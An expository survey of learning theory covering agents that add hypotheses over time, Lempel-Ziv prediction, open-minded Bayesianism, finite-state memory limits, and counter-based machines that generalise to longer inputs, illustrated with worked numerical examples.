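When every hypothesis on an agent's list turns out to be false, the agent can add new ones. If it keeps doing this, its list is finite at every moment but grows without limit. Theorems about finite classes don't cover this case, because they assume a fixed finite list that contains the truth from the start. Guarantees for a growing list therefore need different proofs and are usually weaker.

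### A budget for new environments

Sunehag and Hutter extend their optimistic agent to a countably infinite class of environments. The agent starts with the first few environments in a numbered list and adds the others in order. In the simplest version, every environment is deterministic and the agent maximizes only the next reward. As before, it acts on the most optimistic prediction and deletes the environments whose predictions prove wrong.

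A budget function N(t) determines when the agent adds the next environment. N(t) must grow without limit, but it can grow as slowly as the designer likes. The agent counts the steps so far at which its environments disagreed about the reward for the action it chose. If this count is below N(t), it adds the next environment. Otherwise it waits, so it resolves old disagreements before creating new ones.

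The agent always adds the true environment eventually, because the additions never stop for good. If they did, the agent would have a finite list. Each disagreement deletes at least one environment, so the disagreements would stop too. The budget would then exceed the count, and the additions would resume.

Once the truth has entered, the agent can choose a worse action than necessary only when its environments disagree about that action, for the same reason as with a fixed list. The theorem is therefore

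errors up to step t ≤ disagreements up to step t + C,

where C is the number of steps before the truth enters. The agent may be wrong at every one of those steps. With a fixed list that contains the truth from the start, C is zero and there is at most one disagreement for each false environment.

This rule lets the agent add too many environments while they happen to agree. Suppose the budget is √t and the first 10,000 environments make identical predictions for 10,000 steps, so the agent adds one at every step. If the environments then fail one at a time, the agent can make 10,000 errors in a row, although its budget at step 20,000 is only 141.

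Sunehag and Hutter therefore consider a second version, in which the budget also caps the number of environments admitted so far. The number of disagreements then always stays below N(t). If N(t)/t shrinks to zero, so does the agent's share of errors.

The designer has to choose between finding the truth quickly and making few errors afterward. Suppose the true environment is fiftieth on the list.

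| | Budget √t | Budget log₂ t |
|---|---|---|
| Truth enters near step | 2,500 | 2^50, or about 10^15 |
| Limit on disagreements in the first million steps | 1,000 | 20 |
| Limit on disagreements in the first 2^50 steps | 34 million | 50 |

At one step per second, the truth enters after about 42 minutes with the square-root budget and after 36 million years with the logarithmic one. The logarithmic budget gives the smaller bound on total errors only after about 2^100 steps. If the truth were second on the list, both budgets would admit it near step 4, and the logarithmic one would give the smaller bound after step 16. The best budget depends on the truth's position on the list, which the agent doesn't know.

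The agent also can't tell when it has found the true environment, so it has to keep adding environments. Suppose a green button always gives a reward of 0.8 and a red one always gives 0. The true environment is first on the list, and each later environment i predicts that red will give a reward of 1 from step i² on. With the square-root budget, each false environment enters at about the time its prediction becomes testable. The agent presses red, receives nothing and deletes the environment. It makes about 1,000 such errors in the first million steps and never stops making them. If the list stopped at the fiftieth environment, the last error would come at step 2,500.

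The proof for a fixed list relies on the deletions eventually stopping, after which the agent acts optimally forever. That argument fails for an agent that adds environments as data arrive, even though it holds finitely many at every step. The weaker guarantee that errors become rare requires the budget.

If the agent also cares about later rewards, adding an environment to its list can change its plans before any prediction has failed. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an error tolerance of 0.1, each addition after the true environment is on the list can then cause up to about 92 bad steps, twice the limit for each contradiction when the list is fixed.

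### Growing lists with chance

The theorem for environments that involve chance is weaker and makes stronger assumptions. This version of the agent never deletes an environment. It relies on the environments' predictions merging with the truth as data accumulate, so every environment must assign positive probability to any event whose true probability is positive.

This condition is very restrictive because it covers events that take infinitely long to check. A fair coin's share of heads approaches 1/2 with probability 1, but for a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, that event has probability 0. The class therefore can't contain two different fixed coin biases. The condition holds for mixtures, such as the forecasts of several Bayesian agents that give different positive weights to the same coin biases. Sunehag and Hutter suggest thinking of the environments in this way.

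The theorem also requires that, after any history, some environment in the class offers at least as much reward as the true environment. Then, with probability 1, the number of errors exceeds the number of disagreements by at most a constant, and every environment is eventually added. But a new environment can disagree with the others for any length of time before their predictions merge, so no choice of budget guarantees that the share of errors shrinks to zero. Sunehag and Hutter consider deleting an environment after a certain number of disagreements more promising, but they leave the proof to future work.

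None of these agents fits in a fixed memory. With the square-root budget, the agent may hold 1,000 environments after a million steps. It also has to keep its whole history to work out what a newly added environment predicts. If memory has room for only 40 environments and the data never contradict any of them, the agent never adds the fiftieth.

The agent also needs a source of new hypotheses. In *Learning agents with evolving hypothesis classes*, Sunehag and Hutter (2013) replace the numbered list with a process that generates hypotheses at random. The agent's beliefs about all possible hypotheses are then only implicit in how often the process produces each one, and its actions depend on a limited set it has drawn so far.

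### Lempel-Ziv prediction

A data compression program can build its own growing model from the data. The Lempel-Ziv algorithm splits a sequence into phrases, each of which is the shortest string that is not already a phrase. It splits 010101010101 into

0, 1, 01, 010, 10, 101.

Every phrase longer than one bit is an earlier phrase plus one new bit, so a compressed file can record 101 as "phrase 5, then 1". The list of phrases has no maximum length.

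*Universal Prediction of Individual Sequences* (Feder, Merhav and Gutman, 1992) uses these phrases to predict the next bit. The phrases form a tree that branches at each bit. As the predictor reads a new phrase, it moves down the tree, and at each point it looks up how often 0 and 1 came next when earlier phrases passed through that point. It turns these counts into probabilities with Laplace's rule. After the 12 bits above, the counts are as follows.

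| Current phrase so far | Bits that came next | Probability of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1, 1 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 0, 0 | 1/4 |
| 01 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 010 or 101 | none yet | 1/2 |

The thirteenth bit starts a new phrase, so the predictor guesses at random, even though the pattern is obvious. If that bit is 0, the predictor guesses 1 next. If that guess is right, it then guesses 0 with about 79 percent probability.

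If the estimated probability of a 1 is far enough from 1/2, the predictor guesses the more likely bit. Closer to 1/2, it guesses at random, and its chance of guessing 1 rises smoothly with the estimate. Feder and colleagues show why this smooth rule matters, using a simpler predictor that keeps one pair of counts for the whole sequence. If that predictor always guesses the more common bit so far and flips a coin when the counts are tied, it is wrong 75 percent of the time on 010101…, while a constant guess is wrong only 50 percent of the time. With the smooth rule, its expected share of errors on any sequence of n bits is at most about 1/√n above that of the best constant guess, which is one percentage point for 10,000 bits.

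The Lempel-Ziv predictor often guesses poorly at the start of each phrase and in parts of the tree it has rarely visited. These guesses make up a smaller share of the total as the phrases get longer. The first million bits of 010101… contain about 2,000 phrases, and the predictor makes about 2,400 errors, or about one in every 400 bits.

### Why it matches every finite-state predictor

Feder and colleagues prove that, on every sequence, the Lempel-Ziv predictor's long-run error rate is no higher than the lowest rate that finite-state predictors can achieve or approach. This holds even if someone chooses the finite-state predictor after seeing the whole sequence. The Lempel-Ziv predictor doesn't require the best predictor's number of states as an input.

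The proof first compares the Lempel-Ziv predictor with Markov predictors. A Markov predictor of order k bases each guess on the last k bits. Once the Lempel-Ziv predictor is more than k bits into a phrase, it uses those k bits and earlier ones too, so its counts separate the data at least as finely. It may use fewer bits only near the start of a phrase. There are only 2^L strings of length L, so the phrases have to get longer, and the first k bits of each phrase become a vanishing share of the data. The number of places in the tree also grows more slowly than the number of bits, so the extra errors per bit from learning the counts vanish too.

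The other half of the proof shows that Markov predictors can do almost as well as any finite-state predictor. The best Markov predictor of order k has a share of errors at most

√(ln S / (2(k + 1)))

above that of the best predictor with S states. The reason is that knowing which of S states a machine is in provides at most log₂ S bits of information. Spread over k + 1 predictions, this gives little help with each one. For 1,024 states, the difference is at most 10 percentage points when k is 346, and at most one point when k is about 35,000. The Lempel-Ziv predictor eventually matches Markov predictors of every order, so it also matches finite-state predictors of every size.

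The learner may take an extremely long time to catch up. After n bits of data, the bound on its remaining disadvantage is proportional to 1/√(log₂ n). Ignoring constants, the bound reaches 10 percentage points only after 2^100 bits.

A Markov predictor whose order grows can achieve the same long-run result, but the order must not grow too fast. With a million bits of data, a predictor of order 10 has an average of about 1,000 bits for each of its 1,024 possible contexts. At order 20 it has about one bit for each, which is too little evidence. Growing the order too slowly delays the discovery of patterns, so the predictor faces the same tradeoff as with the budget for new environments.

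The guarantee holds even if the world runs a copy of the Lempel-Ziv predictor and always produces the bit the predictor is less likely to guess. The predictor is then wrong at least half the time, but the theorem implies that no finite-state predictor can do better on the same sequence in the long run.

A sequence's compressibility doesn't fully determine how predictable it is. Feder and colleagues show that if the best finite-state compressors reduce a sequence to half its length, the lowest achievable error rate can be from 11 to 25 percent. It is 25 percent if half the bits are random and the rest are perfectly predictable, and 11 percent if every guess is equally uncertain.

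### When the dictionary is full

A million bits can contain up to about 70,000 phrases, and longer sequences contain more. If the predictor stops adding phrases and limits its counters, it becomes a machine with a fixed number of states and loses its guarantee against larger machines.

Feder and colleagues point out that a predictor with a maximum Markov order may do worse than one with a higher order. How much worse depends on the sequence. The difference is as large as possible for a repeating cycle of 2,048 bits that contains every 11-bit string exactly once. Each 10-bit string appears twice per cycle, once before a 0 and once before a 1, so a predictor whose guesses depend only on the last ten bits is wrong half the time. A machine with 2,048 states can predict the whole cycle without error.

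Other patterns cause far fewer errors. Every deterministic K-state predictor keeps making errors on a repeating block of K + 1 zeros and a 1, but a predictor that always guesses 0 makes only one error per block. With 1,024 states, that is an error rate of about 0.1 percent.

Limited memory can also leave a predictor permanently less accurate than the best constant guess. Suppose a predictor has 11 states, in which it guesses 1 with probabilities of 0, 10, 20 percent and so on up to 100. It moves up a state after each 1 and down a state after each 0. An alternating sequence can keep it moving between the 50 and 60 percent states, so that it is wrong half the time when the next bit is 1 and 60 percent of the time when the next bit is 0. Its average error rate is then 55 percent, compared with 50 percent for a constant guess. Five percentage points is the largest possible long-run difference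 for this predictor. With 1,024 states, which take ten bits to store, the largest difference is 0.05 points.

Meron and Feder (2004), in *Finite-memory universal prediction of individual sequences*, give bounds on the long-run regret achievable by deterministic and randomized predictors with K states. In *Optimal finite state universal coding of individual sequences*, they study randomized K-state machines that assign probabilities to the next bit instead of guessing it. A fixed memory can therefore be nearly enough to compete with a short, fixed list of simple predictors, but it isn't enough to compete with machines of every size.

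### Weight for a hypothesis nobody has thought of

The Lempel-Ziv predictor never has to assign a plausibility to its future phrases. A Bayesian agent has a harder problem, because its weights add up to 1 over the hypotheses it already has. Any other hypothesis has a weight of zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise that weight. *Bayesian Meta-Reasoning* (2013) points out that Bayes' theorem provides no method for finding new hypotheses, or for rejecting an old one without a specific alternative. *Holes in Bayesian Statistics* (2020) argues that researchers can never fully anticipate the models they will need, and that even a program that combined standard models into ever larger ones would eventually fit the data badly.

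In *New Theory about Old Evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) illustrate the problem with a food inspector who tests dishes for salmonella. The inspector assumes that each dish has a 1 percent chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20 percent chance if it doesn't. All five dishes tested are positive, which has a probability of 10^(−10) under the first hypothesis and 0.00032 under the second. If the two hypotheses started with equal weights, the inspector is now almost certain that the kitchen is careless. But the result was very unlikely under both, which leads the inspector to think of a third hypothesis, that the test strips are contaminated and so every test is positive.

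Wenmackers and Romeijn's solution, open-minded Bayesianism, adds a catch-all hypothesis to the list, which is just the claim that none of the other hypotheses is true. When someone proposes a new hypothesis, the agent takes it out of the catch-all and gives it a weight of its own. The relative weights of the old hypotheses stay the same.

They decline to give the catch-all a numerical weight, and it gives no definite probability to the data, because it is not based on any theory. In what they call the vocal version, the agent keeps symbols for these unknown numbers in its calculations. In the silent version, it leaves the catch-all out and states every weight on the assumption that one of the listed hypotheses is true.

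They recommend a hybrid in which the agent stays silent until a new hypothesis appears. The agent then gives that hypothesis a share of the catch-all's initial weight and recalculates everything as if it had been on the list from the start. If the inspector gives all three hypotheses equal initial weights, the five positive tests make contaminated strips 3,125 times as likely as a careless kitchen. The weight of the careless kitchen falls from almost 100 percent to 0.03 percent without any new tests.

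The disadvantage, which Wenmackers and Romeijn accept, is that all these beliefs are conditional. The inspector can say how the listed explanations compare, but not how likely some other explanation is to be correct. An agent that needs a single forecast to act still has to proceed as if its list were complete.

### Newcomers that fit the past too well

Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, show that all of Wenmackers and Romeijn's versions of open-minded Bayesianism can fail to converge to the right forecasts if the agent keeps accepting false hypotheses after finding the true one. A Bayesian agent with a fixed list of hypotheses would converge with probability 1 if the true one was on it.

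In the silent version, nothing limits the weight of a new hypothesis. Suppose a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, and the agent's list already includes the hypothesis that it does. Occasionally, someone proposes a new hypothesis that gives tails probability 1 on the next flip. If the agent gives each new hypothesis a weight of 0.2, its forecast for tails rises to at least 0.2 each time, when it should be 0.1.

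The hybrid version limits the newcomers' initial weights, because they all come out of the catch-all's weight. But a newcomer can make up for a tiny initial weight by fitting the old data perfectly. Suppose the coin is fair, and the true hypothesis has an initial weight of 1/2. After 100 flips, someone proposes a hypothesis that lists all 100 results correctly and gives the next flip a 90 percent chance of heads. Even if its initial weight is only 2^(−21), the recalculation makes it 2^80 times as likely as the true hypothesis. The agent now forecasts heads with a probability of almost 0.9. Later flips may discredit this newcomer, but another can arrive that fits all the flips up to then. Sterkenburg and de Heide show that if the newcomers are far enough apart, the agent's forecasts never settle down.

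This problem does not arise if the agent eventually stops adding hypotheses, because it then becomes an ordinary Bayesian with a fixed list. Keeping the list finite at every moment does not guarantee this, since the list could still grow forever.

Weights based on description length prevent this failure. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) proposes giving a new hypothesis the weight 2^(−K), where K is the length of its shortest description as a program, and updating that weight on the old evidence. A hypothesis that lists 100 random flips usually takes about 100 bits to describe. Its initial weight of about 2^(−100) cancels the advantage it gains by fitting the flips. No program can calculate K for every hypothesis, but an agent can use the length of the description it has, as long as the coding scheme was fixed before the data arrived.

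Sterkenburg and de Heide's own solution ignores how well new hypotheses fit past data. Their agent treats each new hypothesis as if it had given the old data the same probability the agent did. The hypothesis therefore starts with a limited weight and can gain more only by predicting new data well. If the total weight given to new hypotheses is limited, the agent's forecasts of the next observation converge to the true probabilities once the true hypothesis is among those it considers. The agent also saves memory because it doesn't have to keep old data to score new hypotheses.

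But the old evidence no longer supports the new hypothesis. If the inspector gives contaminated strips a weight of 1/3 after the first five tests, the weight stays at 1/3 until more results arrive. Each further positive test multiplies the odds of contaminated strips against a careless kitchen by five. The inspector has to order more dishes to reach a conclusion that the first five already seemed to justify.

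### Searching with two models at a time

An agent can also consider many hypotheses while holding very few. The agent in Laskey's *The Bounded Bayesian* (2013) has access to only two models at once, its current model and an alternative. At each step it forecasts with the current model and draws an alternative at random. It then scores each model by multiplying the model's initial weight by the probability the model gives to all the data so far, and keeps the one with the higher score.

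Laskey proves that the agent's forecasts converge to those of the true model if the set of possible models is finite and includes the true one, and if the search returns to every model infinitely often. A single model might specify that a patient's disease depends on two particular symptoms and leave the probabilities to be estimated from data, so a finite set of models can cover infinitely many exact hypotheses. When none of the models is true, the search can still settle on the one with the best average log score if these averages converge.

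The agent saves memory on models but not on data, because whenever it draws a new alternative, it has to calculate how well that model would have predicted all the data so far. Laskey considers this unrealistic for a single agent and describes a forgetful version, which compares the current model and the alternative only on data from a trial period of fixed length.

The forgetful agent never converges, because an unlucky trial can always replace a good model with a bad one. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and the agent compares this hypothesis with the false one that it lands heads 40 percent of the time. If both start with equal weight and each trial lasts 11 flips, the false hypothesis ends with more weight in about 25 percent of trials. With 101 flips, this falls to about 2 percent, but an agent that starts with the wrong model takes longer to replace it. Laskey suggests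 starting with short trials and gradually lengthening them. This might restore convergence, but the agent would need ever larger counters, so no fixed memory would be enough.

*Formalizing Neurath's Ship* (2016) similarly models how people learn about cause and effect, using a learner who holds one hypothesis and makes small changes to it. In its experiments, people's judgments depended strongly on their previous ones, though people sometimes switched abruptly to a very different causal model. Such models of search don't explain how the learner became able to propose suitable hypotheses. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) argues that updating alone can't explain this, although a larger Bayesian theory might.

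Laskey's convergence proof may fail if the list of models keeps growing. As data accumulate, each model's weight approaches a limit, and after some point it stays close to that limit. With finitely many models, there is a latest such point, after which the agent can't permanently replace a good model with a bad one. If the list grows forever, there may be no latest point, because at any time some models' weights may still be far from their limits. Holding only two models at a time doesn't help, since the proof depends on how many models the search can ever reach.

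A memory limit of M bits makes the number of reachable models finite again, because the agent can only reach models it can describe in M bits. But the limit also prevents the agent from storing all its data, which the version that converges has to do. The version that forgets data can fit in M bits, but it never stops returning to bad models.

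## A finite rule with a memory that can be extended

The Lempel-Ziv predictor eventually needs more than any fixed amount of memory, but its program stays the same. A few instructions split the data into phrases and count what follows them, however many phrases there are. An agent can therefore follow a finite rule even if its memory has no final limit. A theorist who appeals to bounded memory may be assuming that there are finitely many rules, or that each behavior needs only a fixed number of internal states, and these assumptions differ once memory can grow.

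### Behaviors that fit in a fixed memory

Suppose an agent responds to each observation with one action and never acts at random. Two histories are equivalent if the agent would respond in the same way to whatever came next. For example, an agent might output 1 until it has seen two 1s in a row, and 0 from then on. The histories 0100 and 1010 are equivalent, because neither contains 11 and both end in 0. The history 0101 is not equivalent to them, because after it the agent would respond to a 1 by outputting 0. There are three classes of equivalent histories: those that contain 11, those that don't but end in 1, and all the others.

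A behavior needs only finite memory exactly when its histories fall into finitely many classes. If a machine with K states produces the behavior, any two histories that leave it in the same state are equivalent, so there are at most K classes. Conversely, if there are finitely many classes, we can build a machine with one state for each. The current class and the next observation determine both the agent's action and the new class, so the machine needs to store only the current class. The number of classes is therefore the minimum number of states a machine needs to produce the behavior. This is a version of the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a standard result about which sets of strings a finite machine can recognize.

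Abel and colleagues use a similar count to define when a bounded agent has converged. They count the fewest states that could produce the rest of the agent's behavior in its environment. The behavior has converged once this number can't fall further. Suppose an agent tries a lock's combinations in order, finds that the 500th opens it, and enters that one forever. Its behavior takes 500 states at the start, 400 after 100 failures, and one after the lock opens.

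Nixon (2026), in *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, asks instead which differences in an environment matter to small agents. The environment has finitely many hidden states and runs for a fixed number of steps. Nixon merges two histories of the same length if, for every controller in a chosen family, both lead to the same later observations with the same probabilities. This gives the smallest model that preserves everything those controllers can observe. If the controllers' rules can depend on the time step, the model is also good enough for choosing the best controller in the family, as long as rewards depend only on actions and observations. A small agent may therefore not need a fully detailed model of its world. But the merged model can be inadequate if rewards depend on something hidden, such as which of two doors has a tiger behind it.

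### A short rule that needs growing memory

Now suppose an agent outputs 1 whenever the number of 1s it has seen is a perfect square, such as 1, 4 or 9, and outputs 0 otherwise. No fixed number of states is enough for this. For example, if one history has three 1s and another has five, four more 1s bring the totals to seven and nine, so the outputs differ.

The same argument works for any two totals a < b. Some square n² is larger than b and exceeds the previous square by more than b − a. After n² − b more 1s, the second total is exactly n², while the first is strictly between (n − 1)² and n². Histories with different totals are therefore never equivalent, and there are infinitely many possible totals.

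A few lines of code can describe this behavior, but the program has to keep a count, like a tally of coin flips, that eventually outgrows any fixed memory.

A limit of M bits can therefore define two different finite classes. If M limits only the length of programs, the class includes the perfect-square rule once M is large enough to fit those few lines. The class never includes the rule if M limits working memory, however large M is. But this second class has more machines than M-bit codes can name.

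The same is true of hypotheses about the world. A short program can exactly describe an environment that signals perfect squares, but every finite-state hypothesis about that environment eventually fails.

How many errors a limited memory causes depends on the observations. Suppose the agent has a ten-bit counter that sticks at 1,023, so the agent outputs 0 from then on. If every observation is a 1, it will rarely be wrong, because few totals are squares. Even an agent that always output 0 would be wrong on only 1,000 of the first million steps. But if the observations are 1,024 ones followed by zeros forever, the total stays at 1,024, which is 32², and the agent is wrong at every later step.

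### A separate limit for each task

Every agent built so far has finite memory, but that doesn't mean one memory limit is enough for every task. Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example in *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* A machine reads n bits, a separator and another n bits, and has to determine whether the two strings are the same.

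For any given n, a finite machine can do this by storing the first string, which takes at least 2^n states. With fewer states, two different first strings would leave the machine in the same state. If the second string then equaled one of them, the machine would give the same answer in both cases, and one of those answers would be wrong. Strings of 10 bits need at least 1,024 states, and strings of 20 bits need more than a million. Because this minimum keeps growing with n, no single finite machine works for every length.

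More memory doesn't always close a gap like this. Suppose an agent has to output 0 at every step except the last, where it has to output 1, and nothing in its observations shows which step is the last. For any one length, an agent that counts to that length succeeds, but no agent succeeds at two different lengths, because the shorter task requires a 1 at a step where the longer one requires a 0. Even unlimited memory wouldn't help, because the agent has no information about which length it faces.

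A small machine can also solve a task that has a huge number of solutions. Suppose half of the agent's outputs, rounded down, must be 1s whenever someone checks. A two-state machine that alternates between 0 and 1, starting with 0, always passes. If the only check comes after 20 steps, 184,756 output sequences would pass, and a list of 1,000 deterministic machines can produce at most 1,000 of them in response to the same observations. This finite class leaves out nearly all the solutions, but it still contains a perfect one if it includes the alternating machine.

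### Using the world as a tape

These limits assume that an agent's internal states are its only memory. One could object that a finite-state agent has no such limits if it can use its surroundings as a tape, as the finite part of a Turing machine does.

The objection is correct about the agent and its world taken together, but the agent's own rule is still finite, and the same observations still lead to the same actions. If those actions leave a record in the world that the agent can observe later, its observations can carry information that it has no room to store. Whether the combined system has finitely many states therefore depends on the world as well as the agent.

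Zubić and colleagues prove that a tool with finitely many states doesn't remove the limit. A larger machine can imitate the agent and the tool together by tracking both their states. For example, an agent with 10 bits of memory and a notepad with 20 bits can do only what some machine with about 30 bits can do alone. For this to hold, the tool must also follow a finite rule, because even a tool with one bit of memory could be extremely powerful if something else set the bit to show whether a given program ever stops.

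An unlimited tape removes the limit. Suppose the agent can read the symbol at its current place, replace it, and move one place left or right. To compare two strings, it marks the first unmarked bit of the first string and remembers that bit. It then moves to the first unmarked bit of the second string, checks that the two match, marks it, and goes back for the next bit. The controller only has to remember one bit and its current stage in the routine, so the same controller works for every n.

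Controllers like this can carry out any computation. Zubić and colleagues show that an agent with on the order of log B bits of internal memory can imitate any Turing machine with B states. The agent's fixed program contains a description of that machine, which the agent copies onto the tape and consults as it runs. The tape has to hold the description and all the data, so the agent needs as much storage as before, but most of it is outside the agent.

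### Memory that the rule can't use

A growing memory is useful only if the agent can find things in it. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) study a common transformer design that can write out intermediate steps of any length and reread them. Earlier researchers had shown how to build, for any maximum length, a transformer that correctly evaluates every arithmetic expression up to that length. Qiao and colleagues prove that no single transformer of the design they study can do this for expressions of every length if its numerical precision is fixed. One reason is that the network distinguishes positions by a numerical code, which eventually repeats at fixed precision. Another is that the weight the network gives to a single symbol in a long text can round to zero.

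Unlimited precision solves only part of the problem. In a network with L layers and an input of n symbols, changing any one symbol other than the last changes the numerical output by at most on the order of (ln n)^(L−1)/n. This bound shrinks toward zero as the input grows, but changing one digit in a long sum should still change the answer. The network therefore can't do arithmetic at every length while keeping a fixed margin between the top two candidates for each output symbol.

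Qiao and colleagues solve the problem by putting the network in a loop with an external memory. In their experiment, the memory holds an arithmetic expression. One call to a language model chooses the next operation, a second call carries it out, and a simple tool replaces that operation in the expression with its result. They prove that a loop of this general kind can imitate any Turing machine, even if the networks in it have finite precision.

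They tested the loop on 1,300 expressions with up to 30 operations, using three language models far behind the current best. With 30 operations, the loop was 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate than a single request. On short expressions it sometimes did worse, because an error in any call makes the final answer wrong. For one model, GLM4.5-air, the loop reduced mathematical failures from 341 to 126, but failures from cut-off or badly formatted output rose from 11 to 90. The experiment does not test the impossibility theorem, because a single network could in principle handle expressions with 30 operations.

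### Learning a rule from short examples

Even if a finite rule works at every length, a learner sees only examples of limited length. He and Wu (2027), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, argue that whether short examples are enough depends on what the learner reads to decide what to do. They call a quantity, such as a position or a count, a coordinate if it keeps taking new values as inputs get longer. A coincidence is whether two things match, so its possible values are yes and no at every length.

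Suppose two learners practice reversing strings of up to 40 bits. The first stores each bit under its position and looks up the positions it needs. It has never used position 41, so its training doesn't determine what it will do there.

The second learner has a counter. For each bit it receives, it raises the counter by one and stores the bit with the new value. To answer, it finds the bit most recently stored with the counter's current value, outputs that bit and lowers the counter by one. For the string 1, 0, 0, it stores 1 at value 1, 0 at value 2 and 0 at value 3. It then outputs the 0 at value 3, the 0 at value 2 and the 1 at value 1.

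The second learner's controller never reads the counter's value. Its action depends only on whether it is listening or answering, which symbol it receives, and which symbol the search finds. He and Wu count eight such situations, and inputs of length 2 are enough to produce all of them.

Finitely many situations allow only finitely many rules. If there are eight situations and six possible actions in each, there are 6^8 rules, or about 1.7 million. Every incorrect rule has a shortest input on which it fails. He and Wu define the teaching size as the length of the longest of these inputs. A rule that is correct on every input up to the teaching size can't be one of the incorrect rules, so it is correct on every input its memory can hold.

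A learner that reads a coordinate has no teaching size because, however long the training inputs are, another rule gives the same answers on all of them but a different answer once the coordinate takes a new value.

This is a successful use of a finite class, but the theorem guarantees nothing if no rule in the class is correct. It also doesn't give the teaching size. No general procedure can calculate this size for machines with unlimited counters. If one could, we could determine whether any two such machines always behave alike by testing them on every input up to that size, and no program can solve that problem in general.

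Spare internal states make the teaching size larger. The philosopher Saul Kripke described an operation called "quus", which agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. A controller with spare states can learn a similar rule by counting the symbols and changing its answers after a certain point. He and Wu show that if a correct procedure needs k states and the class allows K, the teaching size is at least K/k, rounded down, minus 1. Reversal needs two controller states, so if the class allows 1,024 (ten bits), the teaching size is at least 511 symbols. Each additional bit roughly doubles this minimum. So it can be better to give a learner a small controller and a large external memory than to put all the memory in the controller.

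### The range of the memory

A physical counter has finitely many values, so He and Wu build theirs from rings. A ring with three positions and a ring with four, both moving one position per step, are first back at their starting positions together after 12 steps. Rings with 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 positions can distinguish 2,310 values but need only 28 units, one for each position.

The number of values is the counter's range, L. He and Wu prove that the machine runs exactly as it would with an unlimited counter, as long as its searches compare only values less than L apart. The procedure for reversing n symbols compares values up to n − 1 apart, so it works for strings of up to L symbols. Since the controller doesn't take the values as input, an engineer can install larger rings after training without changing the rule.

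The theory also predicts how reversal fails beyond the range. The first L answers are correct. For later answers, the counter has shown the same value again since the learner stored the right symbol, so the search finds a newer symbol instead. With random bits, this symbol is right half the time. For a string of n symbols, the expected accuracy is therefore

(L + ½(n − L)) / n.

With a range of 60, the formula gives an accuracy of 75 percent for 120 symbols and 55 percent for 600. When He and Wu tested trained machines with several sets of rings, accuracy differed from the formula's value by 0.27 percentage points on average.

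With unlimited counters, the machine can do whatever a Turing machine with several tapes can do at one step per input symbol. A counter's value corresponds to a position on a tape, and the record found at that value corresponds to the symbol last written there. However many counters it has, the machine can't multiply two numbers if it has to output each digit of the product before the next digits of the factors arrive. With extra computation steps, a multiplier that He and Wu wrote by hand was correct on every test up to length 100.

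### From five symbols to a million

He and Wu built the counters and the search into their machine and trained only the controller. They tested it on 15 tasks, training on inputs of up to 40 symbols and testing on inputs of 41 to 500. Of the machine's 45 training runs, 30 fitted the training lengths, and 27 of those scored at least 99 percent on the longer inputs. They also trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network with a fixed number of internal values. Of the 19 LSTM runs that fitted the training lengths, 12 also scored at least 99 percent on the longer inputs, all on tasks that a finite-state machine can solve. Another 19 Transformer runs fitted the training lengths, but none reached 99 percent on the longer inputs.

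Reversal needed the fewest examples. All three machines trained on strings of at most five symbols worked on longer ones. He and Wu then gave them rings with 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23 positions, for a range of 1,062,347, and each machine reversed a random string of a million symbols without error. Three machines trained on strings of at most three symbols failed on longer ones because they had fitted their examples with some other rule, although those strings were long enough to produce all eight situations of the correct procedure.

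The new rings have only 83 units, but the machine also stores 16 numbers for every symbol it receives, or 16 million numbers for a million symbols.

Addition needs longer examples because a carry can combine with the digits in more ways. The procedure that He and Wu wrote by hand uses counters to keep the digits of the two numbers aligned. The controller adds each pair of digits and the carry, starting from the lowest digit. A third counter keeps track of the 1s so that the controller can detect when the sum is complete. Inputs of nine symbols are long enough to produce every situation in this procedure.

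Even so, machines trained on up to ten symbols learned a form of quus, adding correctly on the sums in their training and making errors on longer ones. After training on up to 20 symbols, the machines gave completely correct answers to at least 99.2 percent of sums of two 100-bit numbers.

No machine with three counters learned multiplication, square roots, sorting five kinds of symbol, or the two bracket tasks. For multiplication and square roots, He and Wu know of no procedure that keeps up with the input. Their sorting procedure needs four counters, and one of the four-counter machines they trained learned to sort correctly at every length they tested. But the bracket tasks need only one counter, and He and Wu wrote controllers by hand that solve both, so training failed to find rules that the finite class contained.

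In another experiment, He and Wu gave the controller a coordinate, the number of the current step. On arithmetic modulo 5, every controller came to depend on it, and accuracy fell to between 29 and 67 percent at length 500. On reversal, the controllers did not depend on it and stayed exact. He and Wu could tell the two cases apart using only inputs of up to 40 symbols, by adding a constant to the step number. This changed 33 to 55 percent of the answers in arithmetic but almost none in reversal.

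### When a lookup table runs out

The simplest finite rule is a lookup table, which lists an action for each of finitely many inputs and one default action for all others. In any single finite environment, a large enough table can do almost as well as the best policy, so good performance in such an environment is no evidence that the agent has learned a pattern.

Performance in larger and larger environments is better evidence. Suppose an agent has to follow a series of arrows, each pointing left or right. There are 2,046 possible series of one to ten arrows, and a table can list them all. If the series can have up to 20 arrows, there are 2,097,150. If the table defaults to "left" for any series it doesn't list, it succeeds on the original 2,046 and on the ten longer series that contain only left arrows. A rule to go wherever the next arrow points succeeds on all 2,097,150.

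A table covers only finitely many starting situations and goals. In all other cases, an agent using it always takes the default action, just as a constant policy would. If an agent's total number of successes eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of every constant policy's total, the agent can't be using a table.

If the agent is a finite-state machine, it must give each of at least two actions in response to infinitely many inputs. Because it has finitely many states, those inputs must pass through loops, and the loops must lead to at least two different actions. In a lookup table, the loops lead only to the default action. This requirement is still weak. A two-state machine that alternates between two actions regardless of its input meets it, and a machine with loops can still fail at tasks such as comparing two strings of any length.

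### Finitely many rules, unlimited behavior

The assumption of finitely many rules can still hold when memory grows. Suppose a controller has 1,024 states and a tape that uses four symbols, so its table has 4,096 entries. Each entry specifies one of 1,024 next states, one of four symbols to write and one of two directions to move, so it has 2^13 possible values. There are therefore at most 2^53,248 such controllers, whether the tape has a thousand cells or is endless.

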